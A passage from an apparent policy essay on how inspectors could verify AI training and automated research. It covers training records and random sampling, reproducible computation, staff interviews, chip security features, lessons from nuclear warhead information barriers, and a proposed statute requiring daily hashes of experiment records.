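A complete training record contains the code, the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. For automated research, it should also include the agents' reasons for choosing each experiment. Keeping these records is easy compared with the other methods, but they are the most sensitive evidence an inspector could ask for, because someone who had them could reproduce the model.

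An inspector can test a training record by loading a saved copy of the model on a trusted computer, repeating a few training steps with the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next saved copy. The inspector does not need to repeat the whole run. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

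If 1 percent of the test case's 35,000 experiment records were false, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record were false, the same check would miss it 99 percent of the time. Sampling can therefore catch widespread misreporting but is unlikely to find a single crucial experiment. It also cannot find an experiment that the laboratory never recorded, so inspectors would need compute accounting or network hashes as well.

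Repeating the work exactly is hard because computers round off numbers, so the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips or when a program does the steps in a different order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector can reproduce a finished model's output exactly on Nvidia hardware if the operator avoids certain operations and records details such as the type of chip, the exact weights and the software versions. Training is harder to reproduce. *OVIG* (2026) proposes accepting small differences between the original and repeated steps, which makes the check more practical but could leave a little room for cheating.

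*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a faster method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The software takes a fingerprint of the model at every update and repeats a random sample of the steps. For the largest model, it added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. A trillion-parameter model would be 500 times larger than that. Liu and Sharma designed the system to let academics prove their results, and their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the software that signs the record. This assumption is risky when the trainer is a government with its own code breakers, though it is reasonable for most academics.

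### Interviewing staff

Interviews need no new technology, and they can reveal what meters would miss, such as an undeclared cluster or an order to falsify records. Large teams have trouble keeping secrets, and Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But an organization can choose a small, loyal group for a forbidden project and coach its members. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how reliable interviews are.

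A project run largely by AI agents would leave even fewer people to interview, mainly managers, security officers and the technicians who maintain the cluster. A technician might know that the chips had been busy for four months without knowing why.

Interviews also put secrets at risk, because an employee can reveal too much and the inspector can't be made to forget it. Limiting questions to an agreed list reduces this risk. Lawfare points out that a computer program has an advantage over a human inspector, because its designers can build it to retain and transmit only what the job requires.

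### Security features inside chips

Some AI chips can already run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran. In principle, inspectors could learn more from these statements than from any outside sensor, because the chip would record which code and data produced a model.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, since researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections. A hardware flaw may also be impossible to fix after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government that owns the chips can also take them apart in private for as long as it likes, which most security designers do not have to plan for.

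### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. In July 1989, American scientists put a radiation detector on the launch tube of a Soviet cruise missile in the Black Sea and confirmed that it held a nuclear warhead. But a detailed radiation reading can also reveal something about a warhead's design, so governments do not normally allow such readings.

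An information barrier is a device that makes a detailed measurement inside a sealed unit and shows only the answer to an agreed question, often as a green or red light. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials on a real, classified plutonium component. It checked six properties, including whether the plutonium was weapons grade and whether there was more than a set amount, without displaying the underlying measurements.

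Britain and Norway began developing another information barrier together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed country and Britain played the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of weapons material. The project showed that a country with nuclear weapons and one without them could design such a device together, but also how hard it is for both to trust the finished machine. The host must be sure that the device does not store or transmit secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged the light. Whichever side had the device last could have altered it.

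These barriers could also prove only that an object had properties a warhead should have, not that it was a warhead. In 2016, Princeton physicists reported testing a method that compares an object with a trusted example without recording a secret image of either. They used arrangements of metal cubes instead of weapons. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

### What a barrier for AI would have to prove

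For AI, the sealed unit would be a computer that examines a laboratory's records and releases only an agreed answer, such as whether any training run had passed 10^26 operations. Both sides would have to be convinced that the records are genuine and complete, that the program answers the question correctly, and that nothing except the answer gets out.

Completeness is harder to prove for AI than for a warhead. A host cannot change the radiation that plutonium gives off, but a laboratory writes its own records and could prepare a false set. Inspectors therefore need evidence that was recorded during the work and that the laboratory cannot alter later, such as hashes from a network tap or readings from a meter the inspectors control.

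Cankaya's working paper combines these pieces. Taps would give inspectors hashes of the cluster's traffic. When inspectors challenged a sample, the laboratory would bring the original data to a sealed room, where computers from different suppliers would repeat the calculations and check one another's results. Neither side would have to trust a chip made by the other, but both would have to guard the room and inspect its wiring. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. The paper is a draft on which Cankaya invites criticism, and nobody has built the full system.

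Smaller demonstrations have worked among willing partners. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested a way to run confidential safety evaluations with code that all of them could inspect. However, none of the partners was trying to deceive the others or steal their secrets.

A barrier also needs a question that a program can answer, such as "Did total training exceed 10^26 operations?" Whether AI systems did most of the research is a matter of judgment, so the parties could ask narrower questions instead, such as how many experiments started without a person reading the plan, although they would have to agree on what counts as reading. They would also have to limit the number of questions, because enough yes-or-no answers could reveal a secret.

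Even a good system will produce unexplained results. A mismatch between a record and its hash could come from a faulty chip, a software bug or an attempt to cheat. A cheater can go undetected if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every one as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that would eventually identify the cause.

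### Domestic and foreign inspectors

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with greater access can often do without technology that does not exist yet. An American inspector with the right clearances could read the laboratory's code, compare the job schedule with the chip count, and question the staff about particular experiments. The inspector would need no sealed room or special network tap, so Congress could require such checks now. For enforcing a numerical limit, these checks would probably be more reliable than anything foreign inspectors could do in the next few years.

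A domestic inspector, however, depends on the government under inspection for a clearance and often for the job itself. Foreign inspectors would be free of that dependence, but they would see much less. They could count chips and read a power meter, but no government would let them read warhead simulation code to check that it was not an AI program. If a cluster ran both simulations and AI programs, they would have to rely on imperfect power measurements or insist that the laboratory move its AI work to separate machines.

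Some of the tools designed for foreign inspectors could make domestic ones harder to obstruct. A laboratory could send Congress hashes of its experiment records every day. The hashes would not reveal what the agents had discovered, so even committee members outside the program could safely hold them. If the president then removed the inspector, a later investigator could use the hashes to tell whether anyone had altered or deleted the records. A statute could require this with existing technology:

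> Each laboratory shall record every AI training job and experiment as it runs. Each day it shall send a hash of every new record to the oversight board and to the congressional committees that oversee the laboratory. It shall keep the original records for ten years.

The hashes would not prove that the records were true or complete when the laboratory made them. An inspector would still have to compare the records with the chip count and the power readings, and repeat some of the computing. The number of hashes would reveal how busy the laboratory was, which an agency might want to hide from a foreign government but would have less reason to hide from Congress.
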